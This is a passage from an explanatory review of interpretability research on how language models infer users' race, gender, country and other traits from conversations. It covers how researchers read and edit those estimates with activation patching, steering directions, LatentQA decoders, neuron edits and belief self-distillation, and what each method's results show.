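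To choose the layers, they used *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the cued conversation and saved the last token's vector at one layer. Then they ran the neutral conversation with the saved vector in place of its own, and checked whether the probabilities for the next token moved towards those of the cued run. Their measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. A layer's score is

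score = 1 − (gap after the swap) / (original gap + 0.005)

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at the ends. If the original gap is 0.20 and the swap reduces it to 0.05, the score is 0.76, so that layer's vector carries about three quarters of the cue's effect on the next token. The researchers left out the 40% of pairs with the smallest original gaps, averaged the scores over the rest, and kept the ten best layers.

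This procedure favours late layers. At the last layer, the vector at the final token fully determines the next prediction, so copying it from the cued run always reproduces that run's prediction exactly, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. Activations near the output must also largely reflect which title the model is about to name, so a match between changed activations and changed recommendations is less surprising there than in the middle of the model.

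Across the 50 pairs, *s* correlated strongly with the change in recommendations in the conditions with the strongest effects. The correlation was highest for Asian cues on Llama-3-8B, at r = 0.87. For Black cues, it ranged across the five models from 0.49 to 0.82 for plot distance and from 0.72 to 0.85 for the share of tagged films. It was near zero in several conditions where behaviour hardly changed, and it never exceeded 0.34 for White cues. The contrast between the strong and weak correlations adds little evidence, because any correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities barely varies.

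In tests on Llama, the pattern also held for books and articles, though not for every cue. With female cues, the correlation with tagged content was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

### Two cues at once

Real users have a race, a gender and an age at the same time, so Yan and colleagues also wrote conversations with two cues to one identity and two to another. To measure each identity's effect alone, they replaced the other's cues with filler. In the three models they checked, both sets of cues together changed the plot summaries 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. If cues to race alone changed the summaries by 0.20 and cues to gender alone by 0.10, both together would change them by about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30.

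Inside the model, the cues combined more simply. The researchers tried to rebuild the activation difference for the mixed conversation, v_AB, from the differences for each identity alone:

v_AB ≈ a·v_A + b·v_B

On Llama, with race and gender, the best weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, a little below the 1 that exact addition would give for each. The two vectors left 30% to 42% of the mixed vector unexplained, depending on the model. The fit was much worse with only one of the two vectors, and there was almost no fit with vectors from another conversation. So the models seem to register both sets of cues.

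The effects of race and gender cues on the answer can compete, possibly because the list has room for only five films. When Llama received cues that the user was a Black woman, the share of films with racial associations rose by 0.216, but the share with gender associations rose by only 0.028. For the other five combinations of race and gender, the share with gender associations rose by 0.08 to 0.14. Such interactions were rare, with only 12 of 405 comparisons remaining significant after correction for multiple testing.

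The measure may also account for part of the shortfall, because any rewording can change a list slightly and adding two distances counts that background change twice. A stricter comparison, which counts tagged films and corrects for the neutral list, differed from simple addition by an average of only 0.0007 for the first identity in each pair.

### Taking the direction out

To remove the influence of race, for example, the researchers averaged the activation differences from race cues across conversations, subtracted the component along the direction for the other identity in the conversation, and scaled the result to length 1. As the model wrote its list, they removed this direction from the model's activations at the few layers that had scored highest in the patching test.

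Karvonen and Marks (2025) earlier applied a similar idea to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They edited race and gender directions in models that assess job applicants, and Yan and colleagues report that this worked better than prompts against bias. Karvonen and Marks also describe setting the reading to the midpoint between two groups' averages, because a reading of zero may itself suggest one of the groups. Yan's team used plain removal, with strengths (α) from 0.5 to 5. A strength of 1 is exact removal, and anything higher overshoots.

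The experiment covered three models, three pairs of identities and two possible targets in each pair, for 18 settings in all. Targeted content fell significantly in seven of them. The table compares Mistral-7B's gender edit, which had the largest effect, with Qwen3-8B's race edit. The figures are changes in the share of the five films that counted as targeted content, so −0.2 would mean one fewer such film per list.

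| | Mistral-7B: gender edit, conversations with race and gender cues | Qwen3-8B: race edit, conversations with race and age cues |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted films, exact removal (α = 1) | −0.009 | −0.059 |
| Targeted films, most effective strength | −0.169 (α = 5) | −0.130 (α = 4) |
| Targeted films, prompt to ignore the attribute | +0.022 | −0.049 |
| Films tagged with the other identity, most effective strength | +0.004 | −0.104 |

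On Mistral, pushing against the direction at α = 5, far beyond exact removal, cut an average of 0.85 gendered films from each list and did not change the racial content. Exact removal had almost no effect, cutting about one gendered film in every 22 lists. The stronger edit looks very precise, but it is weak evidence that the direction produced the gendered films in the first place, because exact removal should then have been enough.

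Qwen's race edit is better evidence of causation. Exact removal reduced racial content by about 0.3 of a film per list, while a random edit of the same size at every token did not reduce it at all. But at its most effective strength, the race edit reduced age-related content almost as much as racial content. In another Qwen setting, an edit aimed at gender lowered gendered content by 0.030 and age-related content by 0.128.

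Of the seven settings where targeted content fell, content associated with the other identity was unchanged in three: two gender edits on Mistral and one race edit on Llama. The Llama result is fragile because the drop was 0.15 of a film per list, with p = 0.02, and the researchers had picked the most effective of several edit strengths in each of the 18 settings.

### Against a simple request

A user or developer could instead ask the model to ignore demographics. On plot distance, the edit matched or outperformed such a prompt in 16 of the 18 settings. Its effect was up to 9.2 times as large as the prompt's on Qwen and up to 23.3 times as large on Mistral, where the prompt had almost no effect. But plot distance is a lenient measure, because any movement away from the list that the cue alone would have produced raises the score, and almost any strong edit causes some movement.

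The counts of tagged films are less one-sided. On Qwen, the edit did better than the prompt in all six settings, though at exact strength its advantage in the table is small. On Llama, the prompt did better in four of six. For instance, in conversations with race and gender cues, the prompt lowered gendered content by 0.076, while the edit raised it by 0.014. Prompts have also had mixed results on real conversations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked two models in 2026 to avoid bias towards any group, the number of significant differences between groups fell from 13 to 1 on political questions but did not change on questions about salary or government benefits.

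The edits did little harm to general ability. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5. The overlap between the edited and original recommendation lists was 0.76 to 0.89 at α = 1 but only 0.39 to 0.59 at α = 5, so the strongest edits replaced many films. Nobody checked whether users would have liked the new lists as much. Some of the model's adaptation to the user was also useful, as Yan and colleagues point out, since a child who asks for films should get films for children.

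### An identity or a topic

The researchers don't claim that the models inferred who the user was. A hint such as a mention of Kwanzaa also introduces a topic, and the topic alone could change the recommendations even if the model formed no estimate of the user. Similarly, word counts could match the Harvard probes without any such estimate. The researchers also didn't run a probe after the edit, so it is unknown whether the identity could still be read from the activations.

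An extra check supports the idea that the directions represent an identity. It used a second set of directions, computed from conversations in which the user states the identity outright. Removing these also moved the recommendations away from the cued ones in all nine combinations tested, although the effect was usually smaller and sometimes tiny. If a plain statement and a set of hobbies shift the activations in a shared direction, identity is one thing they could have in common. But this check relied on plot distance, usually with strong edits, so some of the movement may have come from the edits disrupting the model more generally.

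Real conversations allow a different kind of test, because the users' identities are known and nobody planted the cues. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models were poor at inferring users' demographics from such conversations and that demographic groups received very similar advice. To find out what did drive the differences, they compared pairs of users who had discussed the same or different topics before asking what salary to request. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users:

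| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The salary advice given to two users with the same topic and group differs by almost $1,500. A change of topic adds about $180 to that difference, and a change of group adds $3 to $14, so much of the variation comes from something else. This dataset sorts topics into only 22 broad clusters, and narrower ones would probably explain more. On a second dataset with 560 topics, a statistical model that included topic, wording, emotion and demographics accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice, and topics were the strongest predictors.

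Topics can stand in for demographics because different groups talk about different things. Younger users discuss job searches more often, and conversations about job searches lead to lower recommended salaries, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations even if the model doesn't estimate their age. Topic accounts for only part of the differences between groups, since adding it to the statistical models reduced the influence of demographics by about 14%.

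Some effects of a conversation's topic are hard to explain by any estimate the model makes of the user. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal advice more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

Still, an effect of topic doesn't rule out an estimate. A model may infer that users who ask about luxury travel are rich even when someone else chose the question, as happened with most opening questions in the second dataset. The study also differs from the film experiment in how much the user reveals. Five stereotyped hints in five turns are far more than most people give, and a model might form an estimate from these but not from an ordinary chat.

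If a model reduced every cue to one estimate, such as "this user is Black", and answered on that basis, different cues to the same identity should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. They signalled a user's race with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The changes correlated at only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue to the same race, but at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same.

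The second figure probably makes race seem to matter less than it does. The names and labels came in an added line of "memory" about the user, and the baseline prompt had no such line, so the line itself may have caused part of the shared change. The weak agreement between cues is harder to dismiss. Dialect agreed least with the other cues, at about 0.49, while names and explicit labels agreed at 0.84, perhaps partly because they shared a format. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the differences between groups depend on the cue, and that highly explicit cues produce the strongest bias. A direction computed from foods and hobbies may therefore miss much of how a name or dialect changes the answer.

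## Transluce's decoders: reading the estimate that a model's answers reveal

Transluce, an AI research laboratory, started from the model's answers instead of the user's cues. In a November 2025 study of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, Choi and colleagues identified the assumptions about the user implicit in each model's answers. They then trained a second model to predict these assumptions from the first model's activations, and used the second model to edit those activations.

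### Where to renew a driving licence

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that gives the rate for the euro is treating the user as French, or at least as someone from the euro area. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model has inferred where the user is from if it also answers "what is the capital" with Paris, and switches to Japanese answers when the user mentions a famous crossing in Tokyo. However, the topic alone could again produce these answers.

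To measure a revealed belief, the researchers ask the model follow-up questions that don't mention the attribute but whose answers depend on it. "Where can I renew my driver's license?" works for nationality because a useful answer has to assume a country. A model that directs the user to a renewal centre in Tokyo has assumed the country is Japan.

The researchers sample several answers and pass each one to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge gets a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the assistant was assuming, if any. Because the order of the options can influence a language model, the researchers repeat the question with the options shuffled. The revealed belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible value *a*:

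p(a) = average of the judge's probability for *a*, over all sampled answers and option orders

Transluce used two sampled answers and ten orders for most of its training data, so each probability is the average of 20 judgments. If the judge gave Japan an average of 0.9 on the first answer and 0.5 on the second, the revealed belief would be 70% Japan.

The models also tend to use defaults, such as assuming that a user is American, when nothing suggests otherwise. An answer that matches a default is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred something about the user. So the researchers measure p(a) again without the information about the user, and keep an example only if the information raised the probability of the right value by more than 0.01 and made that value the most likely one.

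They then judge a method of reading the user estimate by three measures:

- **Consistency** is how often the reading matches the revealed belief.
- **Control** is how often an edit that changes the reading to a chosen value also changes the revealed belief to that value.
- **Decoder-control alignment** is how often the reading and the revealed belief match while an edit is in place, whether or not the edit has reached its target.

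Alignment can be high even when control is low. If an edit meant to change the estimate to "Lebanon" leaves both the decoder's reading and the model's answers at "Switzerland", the edit has failed but the reading is still accurate.

### Four examples out of five thrown away

To train the second model, the researchers needed many conversations with a known revealed belief, so they created a dataset called SynthSys. It covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often the user exercises. Each example pairs a user's message with a system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. For example, the system prompt might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat per day.

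Only about 20% of such pairs (78,964 of 399,232) passed the filter for the 8B model, and 26% passed for the 70B model. In the other cases, the answer didn't clearly reflect the system prompt, perhaps because the model ignored it or because a good answer didn't depend on it. The filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means that accuracy on this dataset is measured only on cases where the model's answers made its assumption plain.

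The cues in SynthSys are also much more explicit than those in ordinary conversation, so the researchers tested their method on other data. They made a second dataset, SelfDescribe, in which users reveal their gender, country, occupation or religion through stereotypical remarks about themselves. For example, one user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew. They also used PRISM, a public dataset of real conversations with language models, in which the participants filled in a survey about themselves.

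### A copy of the model that answers questions about activations

The second model is a *decoder*. It uses LatentQA, a method from 2024 in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations in plain language. The decoder starts as an exact copy of the model under study, so it can already process activations of the same kind. It works as follows:

1. The original model processes a conversation, and the researchers record its activations at the tokens of the user's message. They leave out the system prompt's tokens so that the decoder can't simply read the answer there, but attention has already carried some of the system prompt's information into the message.
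2. The decoder receives a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
3. As the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers replace its activations at those positions with the recorded ones.
4. The decoder answers the question. During training, the researchers adjust a small set of added weights to make the right answer more likely.

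Two other models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the training questions and answers, nearly 490,000 of them for the 8B model. The questions vary in form and directness, and this variety is the decoder's main advantage over a linear probe, which needs a new set of weights for every attribute. The decoder can take a question about an attribute that was absent from its training data.

The researchers tested this by keeping six attributes, including gender, age and religion, out of the training data. On these attributes, the 8B decoders did about as well as, or better than, asking the original model an open question about the user, except on the countries, occupations and religions in SelfDescribe. A second set of decoders, trained on all 80 attributes, beat linear probes trained on the same data when the conversation format changed. The probes were at a disadvantage, though, because they read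 only the last five tokens before the reply, while the decoders read the user's whole message.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises such tests as narrow because an unseen attribute is still much like the ones in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists generalisation among the open problems for LatentQA decoders.

### Real conversations

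People in PRISM rarely say who they are. In one example, a man asks how to make extra money to pay off his credit card debt. (Cues are not always so faint. Coding tools can put a user's email address in front of the model, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, point out in a later study that Transluce also published.)

With so little information about the user, the follow-up question itself can determine the result. When the researchers asked the models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests without a heavy bias, which asked for an imaginary obituary of the user and an imaginary Wikipedia infobox (the panel of facts beside a biography). Both worked only for gender and only on the 8B model. The researchers kept a conversation if the answers to both requests gave the user the same gender,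 even if it was wrong.

An infobox is a much less natural test than a driving licence. It prompts the model to state facts about the user, so the result is close to a stated estimate, although the fictional frame may get around a refusal. The test also can't show whether the same assumption would influence advice about debt.

On these conversations, the 8B model's decoder named the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. Both figures are weak, since guessing would be right about half the time. But 73% of the time, the decoder matched the belief that the model's answers revealed, which was better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders, as probes often are.

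The 70B model gave much worse direct answers:

| Llama-3.1-70B on real conversations | Share that match the user's true gender |
|---|---|
| Decoder | 47% |
| Asking directly, open question | 26% |
| Asking directly, multiple choice | 6% |

Random guessing among a few options can't explain a score of 6%. The model must have mostly chosen an option that was seldom right, presumably "non-binary", or otherwise avoided the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, asking them may become a less reliable way to learn what they assume. Their evidence is one comparison between two models from the same family, on an attribute that chatbots tend to be careful about. The decoder's 47% is no better than guessing at random between male and female. Its answers might still match what the 70B model assumes, but the researchers had no unbiased request for measuring that model's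 revealed belief.

### Turning the reader into an editor

Because the decoder is a neural network, researchers can calculate how a small change in each activation would affect its answer. The list of these sensitivities is called the *gradient*. To change the estimate of a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, they keep the decoder's weights fixed and repeatedly adjust the activations *h* in whatever way makes "Lebanon" a more likely answer:

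h ← h + η × (gradient of log P with respect to h)

Here P is the probability that the decoder answers "Lebanon", and η sets the step size. The study used 20 steps with η = 0.003 and the standard Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each activation, so each activation could move by about 0.06 in total. The study had GPT-5.1 write ten questions and answers for each target, to avoid an edit that works for only one phrasing. Some questions were indirect, such as one about the model's estimate of the user's language, for which the right answer was Arabic.

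The researchers then put the edited activations back into the original model at the tokens of the user's message and had it generate a reply. Unlike the steering vectors in earlier sections, each edit is made for one conversation. It also requires no labeled examples of Lebanese users, only a decoder that can answer a question about the user's country.

They ran these tests on SelfDescribe, with up to ten users for each pair of original and target values. For gender, they measured the probability that the model would continue an unfinished infobox with the target gender. For country, occupation and religion, they let the model complete the infobox and had the judge read it. They didn't test questions like the one about driving licences, so we can't tell from these results whether the edits would have changed practical advice.

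### One layer or all of them

The main version of the decoder came in two forms. One received activations from a single middle layer (layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model). The other received activations from every layer, each inserted at the matching layer of the decoder. Neither form was clearly better at decoding the activations.

Only the all-layer decoder could steer the original model. Over the 20 steps, the decoder's answers switched to the target almost at once, and the original model's answers followed more gradually. The single-layer decoder's answers also switched, but the original model's infoboxes changed much less, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder would have wrongly thought that the edit had worked.

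The single-layer edit may have left too much of the original information in place. While the model writes its reply, attention gathers information from the user's message at every layer. If the message mentions fondue and the edit changes only layer 15, the earlier layers can still pass on everything they encode about fondue. The all-layer edit prevents this, and it can also change about 32 times as many numbers.

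Another of the study's decoders shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It read *keys* and *values*, the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information from earlier tokens. Later tokens have no other access to the user's message, so editing the keys and values at every layer should leave nothing out. This decoder read the model's estimate about as well as the others did, but editing with it failed to steer the model.

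Its failure suggests that a gradient search can exploit the decoder. The search looks for any change that makes the decoder answer "Lebanon", and the easiest one may involve numbers that the decoder relies on but the original model hardly uses when it writes a reply. Alternatively, the 20 small steps may have been enough to change the decoder's answer but too weak to affect the original model. Fuentes and Mueller changed the reading level of answers by adding a vector at one layer, so single-layer edits can work.

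The choice of training data also affected reading and steering differently. This table compares the decoders for the 8B model:

| What the decoder read | Training data | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle layer | SynthSys | Good | Poor |
| All layers | SynthSys | Good | Good for most targets |
| All layers, keys and values | SynthSys | Good | Poor |
| All layers | General LatentQA data | Almost perfect on SelfDescribe, a bit worse on SynthSys | Worse |
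| All layers | SynthSys without the filter | Similar or worse | Almost the same as with the filter |

Training the decoder on the general LatentQA data, which earlier researchers had made for other purposes, made it nearly perfect at reading the model's estimates in the conversations used for the steering tests, but worse at editing them. Removing the filter had roughly the opposite effect. Choi and colleagues do not explain these results. The Harvard team also found that the probes that read the model's estimates most accurately were not the best for editing them.

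Alignment was good for gender but worse for the other attributes, even with the all-layer decoder. This is partly because the decoder switches sooner than the model it reads. The scoring method may also lower the alignment scores, because it multiplies the decoder's probabilities by the original model's and averages the result over the 20 steps. If both gave "Lebanon" a probability of 50% throughout, their probabilities would match exactly, but the score would still be well below the maximum of 1.

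### Neurons for France, India and South Korea

A gradient edit comes from the decoder, so it is bound to change the decoder's answer. For an independent test, the researchers edited the model without using the decoder and checked whether the decoder's answer still changed.

They edited individual *neurons*. In each layer, the MLP computes thousands of intermediate numbers before it adds its output to the residual stream, and each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron. To find the neurons that matter for an answer, they used a method that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe in detail. It gives each neuron a score:

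score = neuron's activation × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

The method calculates the sensitivity on a simplified version of the model, in which certain complicated operations stay fixed at the values they took for that text. This allows all the neurons to be scored in a single backward pass through the network. Arora and colleagues tried it on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 high-scoring neurons that fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, Llama-3.1-8B still named a state capital, but of a different state.

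For the user estimate, Choi and colleagues ran the method on SelfDescribe users to whom the model had assigned the same country. They then searched the results by hand and chose 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They pushed each neuron towards a value that it would exceed only about once in ten million tokens of ordinary web text, at strengths from 10% to 90% of that value, and only while the model processed the user's message.

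Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to enter France as the user's country, and the answers of both the single-layer and the all-layer decoder followed reasonably closely. Alignment was high for many pairs of countries, although neither decoder had seen such edits in training. The words of the conversation stayed the same, so a decoder that depended only on them could not have followed the change.

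This result also clarifies why the single-layer decoder failed to steer the model. The decoder can detect a change in the model's assumption if the change wasn't made through the decoder itself. Its readings become unreliable only when someone searches for an edit that alters them, so reliable readings on unedited conversations don't guarantee that an edit made through the same decoder will work.

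The test is less informative about what the neurons represent. The researchers chose the neurons for their influence on the probability of the country's name, so the neurons might represent France as a topic, regardless of who the user is. If so, turning them up would make "France" a likely entry in the infobox, and a decoder would probably also output "France" in response to a question about the user's country.

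### Two copies of a model, one text

A decoder could also match a model's revealed belief without reading the model's estimate of the user. It might reconstruct the user's words from the activations and then make its own guess about who wrote them. Because the decoder began as a copy of the model under study, its guess would often be the same. For example, both would guess that a user who loves kimchi stew is from South Korea.

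*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a serious possibility for LatentQA in general. On six types of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% accuracy. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the text also scored 64%. The researchers could also recover the text from one layer's activations well enough to answer most types of question about as accurately as the decoder.

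They then trained a model on facts about invented people, which only that model could have learned, and tested whether a decoder could recover them. When the facts matched the stereotypes associated with a person's name, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. The decoder's answers then matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned, so it was apparently filling in its own guesses.

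These experiments concern facts, not users, and used decoders trained on the general LatentQA data, but they still weaken the 73% result on real conversations. The text of those conversations contained everything the decoder needed for a guess, so it may have reconstructed the text from the activations and guessed from that. Comparing its answers with the chatbot's answers to direct questions doesn't rule this out, because a chatbot may be reluctant to tell users what gender it thinks they are, while the decoder has been trained to answer that question. A fairer comparison would give the transcript to a copy of Llama with the same training but no activations. Reconstructing the user's message is less helpful on SynthSys, where a question about calories doesn't reveal how often the user exercises, though the decoder might still recover some of the system prompt's wording from the activations.

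Transluce's next project makes it easier to see what a decoder relies on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compresses the activations before the decoder receives them, keeping only 16 active "concepts" per token from a dictionary of 32,768. Another model writes a description of each concept. After enough training, this decoder answered questions about gender and age, which were missing from its SynthSys training, about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the uncompressed activations.

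In one example, the system prompt says that the user is a woman, and she asks about brain fog. The descriptions of the relevant concepts mention gender identity and words like "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt implies that the user is a man, and the descriptions mention the names Jeff and Luis. So the decoder may receive "male" as something close to a typical man's name. This looks more like an association with men than a conclusion about the user, though automatic descriptions are often imprecise.

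### Whether there is one true estimate

Choi and colleagues concede that consistency and control don't identify a unique representation or guarantee that a decoder has found the model's "true" representation of the user, which they say "may not even be a well-defined object". For most purposes, they consider it enough for a decoder to predict what the model will do, including under a wide range of edits.

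By that standard, the evidence is strongest for a user's gender and country as they appear in an infobox, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The concession also matters for editing, because several decoders in the study gave similar readings of the same conversations, but edits made through them had very different effects on the answers.

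## Belief self-distillation: rewriting thirteen user traits, including motive

Some of Transluce's decoders could read a model's estimate but not edit it. In September 2026, Holmov and colleagues published belief self-distillation, a method that trains for reading and editing together. Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, but here both are copies of the same model. The method also covers traits that the earlier editing experiments left out, including the user's motive.

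### Thirteen questions about the user

The researchers used three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They collected about 58,000 texts, of which 27,000 were real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety research dataset. They added the adversarial prompts because hostile or ill-intentioned users are rare in ordinary chats. They trained on 50,000 of the texts and kept most of the rest for testing.

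For each text, they asked the model thirteen multiple-choice questions about the user:

| Trait | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, non-binary |
| Continent | Europe, Asia, Africa, North America, South America, Australia |
| Education | school, university |
| Political orientation | apolitical, centre, green, left, right |
| Income | low, middle, high |
| Trust in AI | sceptical, trusting |
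| Tolerance for AI errors | low, high |
| Interaction style | transactional, conversational, hostile |
| Intent | benign, adversarial |
| Complexity of reasoning | simple, moderate, sophisticated |
| Truth-seeking | seeks truth, seeks confirmation, seeks to persuade |
| Emotional state | neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad, excited |
| Preferred evidence | anecdotal, intuitive, empirical, theoretical |

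The answers are the model's stated estimates, rather than beliefs inferred from its behavior. A model answering in its own words can refuse or hedge, but with multiple-choice questions the researchers can read off the probability it gives each letter. They asked each question in at least four versions, moved every option through every letter position, and averaged the results. For example, if a model gave "benign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, its estimate would be 80% benign.

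On average, 72% to 78% of the versions agreed with the majority answer, depending on the model. For intent, 92% to 95% agreed. Some traits hardly varied between users, though. Llama, for example, classified 94% of users as university-educated.

### A copy that never sees the conversation

Training requires two copies of the model, both with their weights frozen. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation, and the researchers take its activation *h* at the last token of a single layer. A *read map* A, which is a grid of adjustable weights, compresses the 4,096 numbers in *h* to 128:

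v = A h

The other copy, the student, receives only one of the thirteen questions. A *write map* B expands *v* to full size again, and the researchers add the result to the student's activation at the same layer:

h'_student = h_student + B v

They then compare the student's answer with the estimate that the model gave when it had the whole conversation. If *p* is the probability of an option in that estimate and *q* is the student's probability for the same option, the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

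loss = sum over the options of p × ln(p / q)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the estimate is 80% benign and 20% adversarial. A student with no information might answer 50% for each, for a loss of 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If adding B*v* moves the student's answer to 75% and 25%, the loss falls to 0.007. Training adjusts A and B, which together have about a million weights, to minimize the average loss over all conversations and traits.

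Since *v* is the student's only source of information about the conversation, A has to keep whatever helps with the thirteen answers, and nothing in the training favours keeping the rest. Compression costs little accuracy. Probes on *v* predicted Llama's own answers with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors. (These scores are macro-F1, which gives every option equal weight and has a maximum of 1.)

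Having two maps also means the directions used to read a trait can differ from those used to write it, as with the Harvard team's two sets of probes.

### How often the edits changed the answers

To edit gender, for example, the researchers take the difference between the average *v* for texts where the model chose "female" and for texts where it chose "male". They scale this difference, *d*, to length 1 and write it into the model:

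h' = h + αBd

The team built B to preserve a vector's length, so α has the same meaning as in ordinary steering. For comparison, they also steered with the difference between average activations (using neither map) and with random vectors. They tested 86 pairs of values on each model, with 50 texts per pair, and counted how often the answer flipped. For each method, they report the strength that flipped the most answers, excluding strengths at which the model failed to choose a letter more than 15% of the time.

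| Answers flipped | Belief self-distillation | Ordinary steering | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Llama's result is by far the best of the three. On Qwen, a random edit flips more than a quarter of the answers, and the new method flips only twice as many. Ordinary steering did much worse here than in the Harvard study, but the Harvard team edited ten layers and these edits change only one.

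A flip can also be a small change. The researchers included a text if the model's preferred option led the next one by at least 5 percentage points, so on a question with two options, a shift of just over 2.5 points could reverse an estimate of 52.5% against 47.5%. But the average shift on Llama was 31 points, so the edits usually did more than reverse close estimates.

The edits were not very selective. Editing one trait on Llama also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve, an average of four or five unintended changes per edit. Some of these changes are reasonable, because an edit that makes the model estimate that the user is angry should probably also change its estimate of how hostile the user is. The study gives only the average, which doesn't separate these sensible changes from unwarranted ones, such as a different estimate of the user's continent after an edit to gender.

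Some traits were much easier to edit than others. The edits flipped 86% to 100% of answers about trust in AI and tolerance for errors on all three models. For answers about the user's continent, they flipped 75% on Llama, 32% on OLMo and 18% on Qwen. Holmov and colleagues suggest that a single difference between averages is a poor fit for a trait with six options.

### Training and testing on the same questions

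The comparison with ordinary steering is not quite fair. The researchers trained B to answer multiple-choice questions about the user correctly, then scored it on the same kind of question. They did not train the ordinary steering vectors on such questions.

With *v* and the steering direction unchanged, the trained map B did better than a random map of the same kind on 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 62 on Qwen and 71 on OLMo. So the trained map edits places in the activations where a change has an unusually large effect on these answers. They may not be the places where the model's estimate of the user affects a film recommendation or a piece of advice.

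*v* may even work as a lookup table for the thirteen questions. They have 44 options in total, and *v* has 128 numbers, more than enough to record the probability of every option. The student could get a low loss by looking up the answer to the current question, and an edit would then replace an entry in the table. *v* would not need to contain anything that the model uses when it isn't answering a question about its user.

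Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show that multiple-choice scores can be misleading. They computed a steering vector from questions about social behaviour in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". When they reassigned the letters and applied the same vector, it pushed the model toward the old letter more than toward the intended meaning under all five new assignments. Belief self-distillation avoids this particular error because every option appears at every letter during training and testing.

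However, Gao and colleagues also found disagreements between multiple-choice answers and free text, which rotating the letters doesn't fix. One published steering vector, meant to increase refusals, had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on what the models wrote. Another, meant to make models more sycophantic, showed the reverse pattern. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) likewise reports that steering effects carry over unevenly from multiple choice to free text.

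Free text is therefore a harder test for belief self-distillation, and there is little evidence from it. Holmov and colleagues show a few chosen examples in which an edit changes the main character of a story or the choice of a film. The effect can extend to ordinary writing, then, but we can't tell from these examples how often it does. The study's main quantitative test outside the thirteen questions concerns refusals.

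### Plain statements and natural conversations

To test whether explicit cues affect the activations in the same way as natural conversation, the team wrote 15,000 prompts that each give a cue and then an unrelated task. In one, the user says "I don't have much money" and asks why people have to file tax returns. The team trained probes on these prompts, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with introductions, and compared them with probes trained on the 50,000 collected texts.

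| | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Llama, trained on natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, trained on explicit cues | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, trained on natural conversations | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo, trained on explicit cues | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| OLMo, trained on natural conversations | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Guessing would score about 0.34, so the probes trained on explicit cues are almost useless on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues infer that an explicit cue can produce a different representation of the user than a natural conversation does.

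The near-perfect scores have a simpler explanation. Each option had only four fixed phrasings, and the tests used new tasks but repeated those phrasings, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising sentences from training. In the other direction, probes trained on natural conversations did well on explicit cues, and on Llama their scores did not drop. A plain statement about the user therefore seems to move the activations along some of the same directions as a natural conversation, and the probes trained on explicit cues failed because they had learned to recognise the fixed phrasings.

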